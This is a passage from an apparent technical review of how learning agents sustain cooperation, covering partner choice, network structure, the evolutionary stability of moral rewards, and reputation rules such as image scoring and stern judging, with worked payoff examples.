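When agents remembered only how others had last treated them, exploitation became the most common outcome and mutual cooperation stayed below 20%. Mutual cooperation rose above 40% when both the choosing and the chosen agents updated their views about whom to play with. When Leung and colleagues then had one randomly chosen agent watch each game, it passed 90%. It fell to about 85% in a population of 50, but adding a second observer brought it back above 90%.

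Agents that learned only from their own experience tended to keep choosing the same few partners and did badly when those partners changed their behaviour. Agents that also observed others knew about more agents, so they had more alternatives.

The experiment also shows how unconditional cooperation can weaken a population. When Leung and colleagues raised the rate of random moves from 1% to 5%, more agents learned always to cooperate. This left fewer agents to resist defectors, so mutual cooperation stayed below 80%. In the populations with moral rewards, the reward often teaches agents to cooperate unconditionally, so more learning would not remove this weakness.

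It is also hard to judge an agent's character from a single past move, because one that has just cooperated could be an unconditional cooperator or a conditional one that will retaliate next time. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 selfish learners that could see the last 1, 5 or 10 moves of potential partners. Cooperation emerged more slowly with longer histories, since exploiters could use them to pick out agents that never retaliated. It eventually reached a similar level, once most of the victims had learned to retaliate.

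Showing agents exactly who their partner was reduced cooperation more. When they also saw only one past move, mutual cooperation fell below 30%. Son and colleagues attribute this to cooperators having more to learn. A defector attracts few partners and needs to learn only how to exploit the one it has chosen, while a cooperator attracts many and has to learn to retaliate against each exploiter separately. With histories of 5 or 10 moves, agents relied less on identity and mutual cooperation rose above 50%.

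Both results suggest that agents with moral rewards would be easier to exploit if others knew them better. An agent that learns only from the kindness reward cannot learn to retaliate, as a selfish victim eventually can, so an exploiter that recognized it could return to exploit it indefinitely. Neither Leung and colleagues nor Son and colleagues included moral rewards, so this remains a prediction.

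Besides partner choice, network structure affects how often agents meet again. Son and colleagues placed selfish learners on networks and paired them at random with their neighbours. When any two agents had more than a 20% chance of being linked, most random networks ended in complete mutual defection. Sparser networks often retained some cooperation. An agent with few neighbours soon meets the same partner again, so retaliation is more likely to reach the agent that provoked it. Tennant and colleagues let any agent choose any other, so they could not show whether a deontological or kind agent would do better in a small neighbourhood.

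They also kept the membership of each population fixed. Agents could change how they played but not which reward they learned from, and types that earned little stayed in the population. The deontological agents finished with the lowest game payoffs, yet a population that began with eight of them still had eight after 30,000 episodes.

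## Which moral preferences survive when exploiters earn more

In a real market, users can replace an agent that earns too little. The economists Güth and Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach in 1992 to study which human preferences last under this kind of pressure. A trained agent has a reward in place of a preference, so a moral reward can disappear if the agents trained on it earn too little, even when it guides everything they do.

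In the earlier group of ten, defectors earned 4/3 more per round than kind agents. In a large population where agents meet at random, defectors earn 1 more, regardless of how many agents cooperate. If a share x of the agents cooperate with everyone and the rest are selfish and always defect, a cooperator earns 3x on average and a selfish agent earns 4x + (1 − x) = 1 + 3x. A selfish newcomer among cooperators therefore earns 4, compared with their 3.

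So no reward that makes an agent cooperate unconditionally is stable under selection here, however firmly the agent has learned to cooperate. This includes the utilitarian, kindness and full Kantian rewards.

### When similar agents meet more often

Assortment can reverse the result. Suppose an agent meets its own type with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. The average earnings are then:

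- cooperators: 3r + 3x(1 − r)
- selfish agents: 1 + 3x(1 − r)

The terms with x are the same, so cooperators lead by 3r − 1, whatever the mix. In any donation game the lead is rb − c, and cooperators earn more if

$$r > \frac{c}{b}$$

This is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist Bill Hamilton proposed in 1964 to explain altruism among relatives, where r is their genetic relatedness. The utilitarian weight w and the degree of morality κ have the same threshold, but they determine whether an agent cooperates, while r determines whether cooperating earns more than exploiting. For example, utilitarian agents in a population with r = 0.2 cooperate and die out.

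Alger and Weibull point out that people often meet relatives, neighbours and others who share their culture or religion. AI agents might meet their own type more often if a trading platform admitted only certain models. A model's popularity alone does not create assortment. If 60% of all agents run on one model, its copies often meet each other, but other agents meet them just as often, so r is still 0.

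Alger and Weibull used assortment to work out which preferences survive when agents cannot see each other's preferences. Suppose the residents of a population all play strategy s, and a few newcomers play t. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability r, so it earns

$$(1-r)\,\pi(t,s) + r\,\pi(t,t)$$

on average, where π is again the game payoff. This is the homo moralis formula with κ equal to r. Residents with that degree of morality already choose the strategy that would earn a newcomer the most, which leaves newcomers no way to do better. Alger and Weibull proved that this type is stable against any type that behaves differently, provided that it has a single best response to its own behaviour. They also proved that newcomers can invade a population that has settled on a strategy this type would not choose.

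In the running example with r = 0.5, such residents cooperate and earn 3 each, while a defecting newcomer earns 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. With r = 0.2, they defect and earn 1 each, while a cooperating newcomer earns 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The residents' slight moral preference survives in that case, but they behave as selfish agents would.

The theorem treats r as fixed. Newton (2014), in *The preferences of Homo Moralis are unstable under evolving assortativity*, let r evolve too and found that the result no longer holds. Behaviour is then unstable if an agent could earn more by changing its move alone, or if everyone could do better together. In the running example, cooperation is unstable for the first reason, because a selfish agent that mixes with everybody in a group of cooperators earns 4 instead of 3. Defection is unstable for the second, because a few cooperators that seek each other out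 among defectors earn 3 instead of 1.

In *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023) dispute that Kantian morality wins. They found a loophole in the definition of stability, which counts homo moralis as stable even in games where it has no equilibrium and therefore no earnings to compare. Their example is a joint project in which one player's effort can substitute for the other's. They closed the loophole in two ways, both of which let players randomize. With the first, homo moralis behaved differently from ordinary altruists, and the altruists could invade. With the second, homo moralis resisted invasion, but each of its equilibria was also an equilibrium for altruists.

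The two types behave alike in a donation game, so the dispute doesn't affect which behaviour survives there. But it weakens the claim that evolution favours Kantian rewards over utilitarian ones.

### Visible and hidden preferences

Without assortment, agents meet at random, and which preferences survive depends heavily on what agents know about each other. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya studied this case in 2007. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) summarises their results as showing that evolution favours self-interested behaviour when preferences are hidden. When preferences are fully visible, only outcomes with the highest total payoff can survive.

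A moral preference can make up for the payoff it sacrifices only by changing how others behave, and others can respond only to what they can see. For example, conditional cooperators that can see each other's preferences cooperate among themselves for 3 each and defect against a selfish newcomer, which earns 1. If preferences are hidden and agents meet only once, conditional cooperators have to treat every partner alike. They can either cooperate, which lets the newcomer earn 4, or defect and earn the same 1 as selfish agents.

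A user could make an agent's preferences visible by publishing its reward or instructions, and a reputation for past conduct can serve a similar purpose. Current standards reveal less. *Agent2Agent* requires each agent to publish a card listing its provider, version and capabilities, but *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* points out that the card does not certify how the agent will behave.

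Agents may also fake their preferences. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models agents that can give up some payoff to become more sophisticated, which gives them some chance of deceiving simpler agents about what they intend to do. Efficient behaviour is stable only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the payoff given up divided by the chance that deception succeeds. In the running example, a deviating agent gains 1. If sophistication lowers its payoff by 0.4 per game and deceives a partner half the time, the ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so cooperation breaks down. If deception works only 30% of the time, the ratio is about 1.33 and cooperation survives. Cooperation is therefore harder to sustain when agents give up less payoff to imitate a trustworthy agent, even if detection stays as good as before.

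Agents can also create assortment themselves by choosing their partners. In Wang and Wu's model, agents keep changing partners until no two agents would both prefer each other to their current partners. Purely selfish agents can still get stuck in inefficient play, and utilitarian agents may accept a poor share of a high total. For example, if two partners produce 10 and split it 9 to 1, a utilitarian agent that gets 1 has no reason to leave for a partner that would split 10 evenly, since the total is the same.

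The type that Wang and Wu call *parochial efficient* survives even when preferences are hidden. These agents get no value from dealing with any other type, and they maximize the total payoff among themselves. They leave outsiders for each other, so they cannot lose to exploiters for long. This result is awkward for a designer with utilitarian aims because the agents count only their own kind's welfare. They would also turn away most customers in a mixed market.

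### How strong a moral preference can be

A reward can combine game payoff with a moral bonus, and the size of the bonus turns out to matter a great deal. Avataneo, Norman and Persico (2025), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, studied this for five moral concerns that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues identified in people. Three of them resemble rewards for AI agents:

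- *Care* adds a bonus to the move that leaves the partner best off.
- *Fairness* adds it to the move that makes the two payoffs most equal.
- *Loyalty* adds it to the move that helps a partner who cooperates, or the move that hurts one who defects.

In the running example, all three add a bonus to cooperating with a cooperator. Against a defector, care adds one to cooperating, while fairness and loyalty add one to defecting. (The other two concerns are sanctity, which amounts to homo moralis, and authority, a wish to come out ahead.)

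Avataneo and colleagues assume that agents meet at random and see each other's preferences. They call a preference stable if no small group of newcomers, whatever their preferences, can earn a higher game payoff than the residents who hold it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that the bonus for cooperating with a cooperator, m, must equal the gain from defecting, which is 4 − 3 = 1. If m were smaller, residents would defect against each other, and if it were larger, they would tolerate partners that sometimes defect.

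To see how much cheating they would accept, suppose a partner cooperates with probability p, and there is no bonus for any other outcome. Cooperating brings the resident (3 + m)p, and defecting brings 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p. It therefore cooperates if p > 1/m. A newcomer that cooperates just often enough earns nearly 4 − 1/m, while residents earn 3 from one another:

| Bonus m | Share of defections residents accept | Most a newcomer can earn |
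|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3 |
| 1.25 | up to 20% | 3.2 |
| 2 | up to 50% | 3.5 |
| 5 | up to 80% | 3.8 |

At m = 1, a resident is indifferent between cooperating and defecting with a partner that is certain to cooperate, and defects against any partner that is less certain. Cooperation then depends on residents choosing to cooperate with each other when they are indifferent.

Care can be stable in the prisoner's dilemma if its bonus for cooperating with defectors is small enough, but it is not stable in the volunteer's dilemma from the earlier experiments. In that game, both agents get 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 2 and the defector gets 5. Even a selfish agent cooperates with a defector, because 2 is better than 1, and care strengthens that preference. A newcomer that always defects therefore earns 5, while the residents earn 4 with each other.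 Fairness adds a bonus to mutual defection. If that bonus is more than 1, the resident defects too, and the newcomer earns only 1.

Unlike care, fairness and loyalty can make an agent willing to punish even when punishing lowers its own payoff. Avataneo and colleagues show that, with suitable bonuses, fairness and loyalty are stable in every standard type of two-player, two-move game that has any stable preference.

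Avataneo and colleagues also asked when a moral preference stays stable however much its bonuses grow, which they call *moral overdrive*. In a stag hunt, for example, a huge bonus for hunting together does no harm, because nobody gains by leaving a partner that hunts. But selfish agents could already have hunted together, so the bonus doesn't improve on their best equilibrium. Moral preferences can raise the total payoff above anything selfish agents could sustain in only two types of game, the prisoner's dilemma and the volunteer's dilemma. In both, a bonus that is too large lets exploiters invade. They prove that a moral preference can never both have moral overdrive and improve on the best selfish equilibrium.

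The theorem compares moral agents with selfish agents at their best equilibrium, which selfish learners may not find. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's stag hunts, prosocial rewards helped pairs reach an outcome that selfish pairs often missed. A dominant moral reward can still help when mistrust prevents cooperation, but it doesn't protect cooperation when agents earn more by exploiting cooperators.

### Rewards that leave out game payoff

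Most of the rewards that Tennant and colleagues tested replace the game payoff, which is like making the moral bonus infinitely large. The kindness reward is the clearest case, since being cheated never reduces it.

The equality reward does better, but it is less safe than its results against steady defectors suggested. A newcomer that cooperates 51% of the time, just enough to keep equality agents cooperating, earns about 3.49 from each of them, while they earn 3 from one another. The experiments with fixed types did not include this kind of agent.

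Adding the partner's payoff, multiplied by a weight w, to an agent's reward is equivalent to giving the agent a bonus of 3w whenever it cooperates. The bonus is the same whether the partner cooperates or defects, so no value of w produces the stable preference.

Inequity aversion can have the same effect as a bonus. A guilt weight g is equivalent to a bonus of 4g, so the stable guilt weight is g = 1/4.

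These results favour keeping game payoff in the reward and adding a conditional moral term that is just large enough. In practice, designers cannot set this term exactly, because payoffs differ from one deal to the next. Avataneo and colleagues also show in an online appendix that the prisoner's dilemma has no stable preference if each agent independently has even a small chance of failing to see its partner's preferences. An agent that is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when its partner is certain to cooperate will defect against a stranger that has any chance of defecting.

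How much this matters depends on the size of the error. With m = 1.1, residents accept defection about 9% of the time, and a newcomer gains at most 0.09 a round. Under the switching formula with β = 1, a user who compares 3.09 with 3 switches 52% of the time, barely more than at random. With m = 5, the newcomer's advantage is 0.8 and the user switches 69% of the time. If the error is small, exploiters would spread slowly, and learning or retaliation might stop them first. The theorem excludes those possibilities because its agents play each partner only once.

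### Letting rewards evolve

A designer can evolve a moral reward instead of choosing one. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) did this in the apple-picking games Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent's reward was its game payoff plus the output of a small neural network, whose input was how well all five agents in the group were doing. Agents learned from this reward while selection slowly changed the network.

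Without such a network, groups ended with totals of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. Wang and colleagues then gave each agent its own reward network, grouped the agents at random and copied the networks of those that earned more. Totals were no better in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest, because the rewards tended to evolve towards selfishness.

Two changes led to much more cooperation. The first was sorting agents into groups by how cooperative they had recently been, which in Cleanup meant how much they had cleaned. Sorting had no effect on agents without reward networks, so it helped only when agents could also evolve a concern for others.

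The other change was to give all five agents in a group the same reward network and copy networks according to the group's total payoff. Each agent's policy still competed on that agent's own earnings. Wang and colleagues formed these groups at random, yet the groups did as well as the sorted ones. They also did as well as agents with the hand-designed inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues had used in the same games.

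However, the shared network removes the main threat to an altruistic reward, because altruists never play in a group with agents that have a selfish reward, and a network spreads when its whole group does well. This could describe a platform that sets one reward for all its agents and competes with other platforms on their combined results, but not a market where each user picks an agent and looks only at that agent's earnings.

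The rewards that evolved also differed between the games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. Harvest seemed to need a more complex reward, perhaps to discourage agents from taking too many apples.

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, put relatedness into the reward. Each agent has a string of artificial genes, and its reward is its own payoff plus its partner's payoff weighted by the share of genes they have in common. They trained 64 Q-learners, one for each possible string of six genes with two variants each. The agents could recognize individual partners but not see their genes.

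The agents learned to cooperate with partners whose similarity was above c/b, in line with Hamilton's rule. In the running example, that means partners who share at least three of the six genes. With two shared genes, cooperating and defecting are equally rewarding. Alliances can overlap. An agent that shares half its genes with each of two others would cooperate with both, even if those two share no genes and defect against each other.

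Unlike a fixed weight w, this reward lets an agent help some partners and not others. But the genes in these experiments did not change, so the experiments tested whether learning is stable and did not test selection. An exploiter could also carry the right genes while training on game payoff alone. Agents with similar genes would learn to cooperate with it, and it would earn 4 from each of them. The reward can withstand selection only if an agent's visible similarity reliably indicates the reward it trains on.

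### An AI that cannot defect

A developer could make cooperation credible by building an AI that cannot defect and letting everyone see which AI each agent runs on. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* models what happens when users can choose such an AI. In the model, the AI works at first but then destroys demand for itself.

Users are either selfish, caring only about game payoff, or conditional cooperators, who also get a bonus m from mutual cooperation. Nobody can see which kind another user is. Each user picks either a moral AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one, which does what its user would want. Paired users then see each other's AI and play one round.

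In the running example with m = 2, a conditional cooperator will cooperate if it thinks its partner is at least 50% likely to do so. Without the moral AI, everyone therefore defects if conditional cooperators make up less than half the population. The conditional cooperators would like to cooperate with each other, but they cannot tell who else would.

The moral AI solves this problem. A conditional cooperator that meets a moral AI knows the AI will cooperate, so it cooperates too. Some conditional cooperators start using the moral AI once their type makes up more than 1/(3 + m) of the population, which is 20% when m = 2. Selfish users never adopt it, because they earn more by keeping the option to defect.

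| Conditional cooperators | Users with the moral AI | Average earnings of conditional cooperators | Average earnings of selfish users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 1.31 | 1.75 |
| 30% | 12.5% | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 20% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

When 40% of the population are conditional cooperators, both they and selfish users earn more with the moral AI than the 1 they would get without it. But selfish users gain more, because they defect against every moral AI they meet. As people copy those who earn more, conditional cooperators become rarer, which leaves fewer partners who would respond to a moral AI by cooperating. The decline stops at 20%, half the starting share, when nobody uses the moral AI and everyone defects again.

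Making the moral AI less visible limits the damage. If users can see a partner's AI only 80% of the time, they stop adopting the moral AI when conditional cooperators fall to 25%, so more conditional cooperators remain. A slightly unreliable constraint has the opposite effect. If it fails 10% of the time, conditional cooperators keep adopting the AI until their share falls to about 19%, because they benefit from the commitment but can occasionally defect.

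The right to refuse a partner can prevent the decline. Suppose two users play only if both agree after seeing each other's AI, and otherwise each gets a payoff between 0 and 3. In one equilibrium, everyone, including selfish users, picks the moral AI, refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't, and earns 3. A selfish user who switched to the unconstrained AI would find no partners and earn less.

Refusal doesn't guarantee this outcome. In other equilibria, selfish users still earn more than conditional cooperators, and they don't earn less in any equilibrium. Which equilibrium emerges depends largely on whether refusing unconstrained AIs becomes established before exploitation does.

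The model assumes that users' values change in response to earnings, which may happen much more slowly than AI products change. It also gives users only two products to choose from, but a third could cooperate only with AIs that are sure to cooperate in return. The paper cites a 2004 result by Tennenholtz in which programs that can inspect each other's code sustain cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma. In the running example, two such AIs would earn 3 each, and an unconstrained AI would earn only 1 against either of them. If nobody used the AI that always cooperates, even a selfish user would have no reason to prefer the unconstrained one.

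### Helping everyone or only cooperators

AI agents can also affect which behaviour spreads among the people they deal with. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (2023) compares AIs that help everyone with AIs that help only cooperators, in a human population that plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

In the running example, suppose a share q of each person's encounters is with AI agents. A Samaritan AI gives 3 to cooperators and defectors alike, so cooperators still finish 1 behind defectors. A discriminating AI gives 3 only to cooperators, so they finish 3q − 1 ahead of defectors. This is positive if q is above 1/3, the familiar ratio of c to b.

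This fits the paper's finding that discriminating AIs produce more cooperation than Samaritan AIs when people respond strongly to differences in earnings. When people respond only weakly, they copy one another almost at random, and Samaritan AIs produce more cooperation, probably because they always cooperate and so give people more cooperation to copy.

*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) finds a related pattern in a game where one side makes offers to the other. Under strong selection, AIs that adjusted their offers to the receiver's strategy could make the population fully fair. AIs that made generous offers to everyone achieved partial fairness at best.

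In the prisoner's dilemma study, only the human population evolves, so a Samaritan AI can keep helping exploiters without being replaced for earning too little. In a market, its owner would lose 1 unit of payoff each time it cooperated with a defector. A discriminating AI avoids that loss, but it has to know which strangers have earned its help.

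## Reputation rules that separate punishment from exploitation

An agent that meets a stranger has no shared history with it, but other agents may have dealt with that stranger before. Indirect reciprocity uses what they saw. An agent that helps others earns a good reputation, and third parties later help it in return. This can sustain cooperation even if no two agents ever meet twice.

Researchers usually study reputation rules in a one-sided donation game. In the running example, the donor can give up 1 unit of payoff so that the recipient gains 3, or refuse. Every agent carries a public label, good or bad. After each encounter, an assessment rule gives the donor a new label.

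A *discriminator* is a conditional cooperator that helps recipients labelled good and refuses those labelled bad. If all agents are discriminators labelled good, each gains 3 − 1 = 2 from one turn as recipient and one as donor. A lone agent that always refuses soon gets a bad label and receives nothing from then on. Whether this protection lasts depends on how the assessment rule treats agents that refuse bad recipients.

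### Image scoring and the cost of punishing

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund introduced image scoring, the simplest assessment rule, in 1998. Under this rule, a donor gets a good reputation for helping and a bad one for refusing, whoever the recipient is.

Suppose a discriminator refuses to help an exploiter with a bad reputation. The refusal gives the discriminator a bad reputation too, so a second discriminator refuses to help it and gets a bad reputation in turn. One exploiter can therefore set off a chain of refusals among agents that were all trying to protect themselves.

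Image scoring also gives agents a reason not to punish. A discriminator that refuses a bad recipient saves 1 but loses the 3 that the next donor would have given it, so it ends up 2 worse off than if it had helped. Refusing a good recipient has the same effect, because the donor's new label depends only on its own act. If a good reputation is valuable enough to make helping cooperators worthwhile, it also makes helping exploiters worthwhile.

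The same problem arises when two agents meet repeatedly and one copies the other's last move. Geng and colleagues show that the other agent then does best by always cooperating if γ is above c/b, and by always defecting if γ is below c/b. The other agent never has a reason to copy moves itself.

Tennant and colleagues' deontological rule penalizes an agent for defecting against a partner whose last move was to cooperate. In a fixed pair, the partner made that move towards the agent itself, but in their population of 16 agents, it was often towards someone else. The rule therefore worked as image scoring in the population, with each agent's last move serving as its public score. An agent that had just defected to punish an exploiter lost the rule's protection.

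The penalty depends on whether the agent's own defection was justified, but not on whether its partner's past defections were. An agent can defect against a partner with a bad image without penalty, but doing so still gives the agent a bad image. A rule that gave an agent a bad image only when its act deserved the penalty would remove this inconsistency.

### Simple standing, stern judging and the leading eight

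Under *simple standing*, a donor gets a bad reputation only for refusing to help a good recipient. *Stern judging* is stricter because a donor also gets a bad reputation for helping a bad recipient, such as an exploiter. Under both rules, a donor who refuses to help a bad recipient gets a good reputation.

*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts assessment rules by how much information they use. First-order rules, such as image scoring, use only the donor's act. Second-order rules, such as simple standing and stern judging, also use the recipient's reputation. Third-order rules add the donor's reputation before the act.

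With two acts and two labels, there are 256 possible rules up to the third order and 16 strategies for acting on the labels. In papers from 2004 and 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight pairs of rule and strategy that keep cooperation high and stable. These pairs, called the leading eight, include simple standing and stern judging. The table gives the donor's new label under each rule, and the last column shows what all of the leading eight have in common.

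| Donor's act | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Leading eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any donor helps a good recipient | good | good | good | good |
| Any donor refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Good donor refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | good | good |
| Good donor helps a bad recipient | good | good | bad | either |
| Bad donor helps a bad recipient | good | good | bad | either |
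| Bad donor refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | good | either |

The three entries marked "either" can be filled in eight ways, which gives the eight rules. Image scoring is not one of them because it gives a good donor a bad reputation for refusing to help a bad recipient, which contradicts the third row.

The strategies paired with the eight rules are nearly identical. All donors help good recipients, and good donors refuse to help bad ones. The strategies differ only when both agents are bad. In that case, the donor helps only if helping would restore its good reputation and refusing would not.

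To see why these rules protect cooperation, suppose a donor's next encounter is as a recipient, and the next donor is a discriminator. The following table adds what the donor pays now to what it receives then:

| Donor's act | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Refuses a good recipient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helps a bad recipient | 2 | 2 | −1 |
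| Refuses a bad recipient | 0 | 3 | 3 |

All three rules deter an agent from refusing good recipients, because refusing leaves it 2 worse off. But when an unconditional cooperator and a discriminator both meet a bad recipient, the unconditional cooperator finishes 2 ahead under image scoring, 1 behind under simple standing and 4 behind under stern judging.

This matters because unconditional cooperators can make it possible for exploiters to invade. While everyone has a good reputation, unconditional cooperators earn as much as discriminators, so their share of the population, z, can grow by chance. A rare exploiter gets help only from unconditional cooperators, so it gains 3z over two turns while the others gain 2, and it can invade once z is above two-thirds. Under simple standing and stern judging, unconditional cooperators earn less than discriminators whenever there are a few bad agents,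 which keeps their numbers down, whereas under image scoring it is the discriminators who earn less.

All of this assumes that reputations are public. A discriminator that refuses an exploiter keeps its good reputation only if the next donor agrees that the exploiter was bad.

Punishment is also harder to target in groups, as in Cleanup, where a clean river benefits everyone. Wei and colleagues studied groups of three that can contribute to a shared pool. They found 128 pairs of rule and strategy that sustained high cooperation even when the pool multiplied contributions by only 1.1. In all of them, an agent contributes if both others are good, and a good agent withholds its contribution if exactly one of them is bad. The other good member therefore loses the agent's help too. In 12 of the 128 pairs, if too few agents are good to begin with, the population ends up with nearly everyone bad.

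### How far ahead learners must look

Ohtsuki and Iwasa's results concern selection stability, and Geng and colleagues worked out the conditions for learning stability under the same rules. Their agents use Q-learning on the game payoff alone. Each agent sees its partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise treats the partner as good.

Under image scoring, discriminating is stable if

$$\gamma q > \frac{c}{b}$$

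Refusing a good recipient saves an agent c now, but with probability q the next partner sees the agent's bad reputation and the agent loses b in the next round, discounted by γ. In the running example, helping is the better choice only if γq exceeds 1/3. If agents always see reputations, γ must be above 0.33. If they see them half the time, γ must be above 0.67, and if they see them less than a third of the time, no value of γ is high enough.

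However, this result holds only because Geng and colleagues did not let the agents help bad recipients. If they could, they would gain γqb − c from helping a bad recipient, the same as from helping a good one. This gain is positive exactly when the condition holds, so the agents would learn to help everyone.

For the leading eight, no such restriction is necessary. If agents always see reputations and rarely explore, all eight strategies are stable when

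$$\gamma > \frac{c}{b}$$

In the running example, this means γ above 1/3, the same threshold as for image scoring with q = 1, but now the agents can help bad recipients and have no reason to. Under simple standing, helping one lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and does not improve its reputation. Under stern judging, it also gives the donor a bad reputation.

Reinforcement learners often use discount factors of 0.9 or more, so they easily meet this condition. But the condition only guarantees that agents that already cooperate will continue to. If all agents refuse to help each other, a good reputation brings no help, so no agent gains by earning one.

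In Geng and colleagues' simulations, agents started out in this state, refusing everyone, but populations still reached each of the eight cooperative strategies under the matching rule. Other researchers have found it much harder to get learners to cooperate.

### What learners did in practice

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, had ten Q-learners play a two-sided prisoner's dilemma with randomly chosen partners and public reputations assigned by stern judging. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5, stern judging had almost the same effect as a rule that labels everyone bad. At a ratio of 10, cooperation reached only 40%, whereas evolutionary models with the same rule predict up to 70–75% at a ratio of 5.

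The discount factor was 0.99, far above the stability threshold of 0.2, so impatience was not the cause. Anastassacos and colleagues explain that reputation turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, where respecting reputations is worthwhile only if others do the same. Their agents made 10% of their moves at random throughout, whereas exploration in Geng and colleagues' main simulations fell to 1%. The studies also differ in other ways, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

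The definition of stern judging suggests another obstacle. When an agent always defects, it gets a bad reputation after meeting a good partner and a good reputation after meeting a bad one. If every agent defects, about half of them therefore have good reputations at any time. A good reputation then doesn't help predict how a partner will behave, so an agent that has just started learning has little reason to pay attention to it.

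The agents must also agree on what the labels mean. Suppose everyone cooperates with partners labelled bad and defects against those labelled good. Under stern judging, both acts earn a bad label, so everyone ends up labelled bad and cooperates. This reversed strategy works as well as the ordinary one, but a population split between the two does badly.

Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies at a ratio of 5. The first was to add agents that always followed a discriminating strategy. When these agents made up 20% of the population, the learners reliably learned to cooperate and adopted the same strategy. The fixed agents made a good reputation beneficial and determined which label counted as good.

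The second remedy was a bonus for what the agent's policy would earn against a copy of itself. The reward is a weighted average of this amount and the actual payoff, as in the *homo moralis* formula. (The paper is inconsistent about which of the two gets its preferred weight of 0.6.) Cooperation rose to as much as 75%. Nearly 90% of the learned strategies were conditional, but some populations split between the two meanings of the labels, because the bonus does not determine which meaning agents adopt. Combining the bonus with only 5% fixed discriminators raised cooperation to at least 90%.

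The task became harder when the agents also had to learn how to assign reputations. After each encounter, a randomly chosen third agent labelled both players. Even when half the population were fixed agents, cooperation among the learners reached only 30%. Adding the bonus raised it to 80%, and about 75% of the time the agents settled on image scoring rather than stern judging. Image scoring may be easier to discover because it labels every defector bad, whoever the other player is, so its labels are informative from the start.

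*Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) compared many more rules, in populations split into a majority and a minority. The rules could judge dealings within a group differently from dealings between groups, and agents could take group membership into account. This gave 65,536 combinations of a rule and a strategy for each group. Only 352 were stable, and in 256 of those everybody always refused to cooperate.

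Cooperation was highest and payoffs were fairest when agents used simple standing or stern judging both within and between groups. If they used image scoring within their own group, cooperation broke down completely.

Smit and Santos then trained 50 Q-learners under rules that had looked promising, at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 10. Under some of these rules, the learners failed to reach the cooperative outcome the analysis had shown to be stable. Under stern judging, they fell only slightly short of it, possibly because that rule gives learners a clearer signal. In the running example, a donor under stern judging ends up 4 better off by refusing a bad recipient than by helping, compared with only 1 better off under simple standing. At lower benefit-to-cost ratios, however, success under stern judging depended heavily on how many agents started out as discriminators.

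Mixing rules could also leave only the majority benefiting from cooperation. In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (2024), the same researchers found that this often happened when they combined stern judging within groups with image scoring between them, although learners could still become cooperative and fair.

Another difficulty is that an act affects later rewards only indirectly. If an agent refuses an exploiter today, its label changes, and a stranger may treat it differently several rounds later. Ordinary learning methods have to find this connection in noisy totals of reward. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, trace it explicitly:

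1. The learner watches public behaviour and builds a model of how each of the others acts and assigns reputations.
2. It links these models into a chain that runs from its own act, through its reputation, to the help it later receives.
3. It calculates how a small change in its act would alter its total payoff at the end of the chain, and adjusts its policy accordingly.

Lin and colleagues placed one such learner in an established population that used simple standing or stern judging. Without any moral reward, it earned 99% of what full cooperation would have brought. Several standard methods learned to treat everyone alike. The rest of the population did not learn, so the newcomer only had to work out rules that everyone else already followed.

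*Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies the harder case, in which every agent learns. Its agents learn from game payoff alone both how to rate others and how to act on the ratings, except that an added training term draws each agent's opinions towards the average of its neighbours'. In populations of ten, shared ways of rating others emerged together with cooperation. Cooperation therefore does not always require seeded agents or bonuses, but this method does build in a tendency to agree.

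### A moral reward built on stern judging

Some researchers have already made reputation part of the reward. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025), an agent's neighbours rate it from 0 to 1, and its reward is

$$\text{reward} = \beta \times \text{payoff} + (1-\beta) \times \text{reputation} \times \text{payoff}$$

With β = 0.5, an agent with a perfect reputation keeps its whole payoff, while one with the worst reputation keeps half. In the running example, an agent with the worst reputation gets 2 for exploiting a cooperator, less than the 3 that an agent with a perfect reputation gets for mutual cooperation.

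Song and colleagues warn that the exact formula matters for rewards of this kind. For example, this formula halves losses as well as gains for an agent with a bad reputation, so being exploited hurts that agent less in a game with negative payoffs. The neighbours also learn to give the ratings that raise their own rewards, so their ratings may not follow stern judging.

A designer could encode stern judging directly by adding a bonus m to the game payoff:

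$$\text{reward} = \text{payoff} + \begin{cases} m & \text{if the agent cooperates with a good partner or defects against a bad one} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

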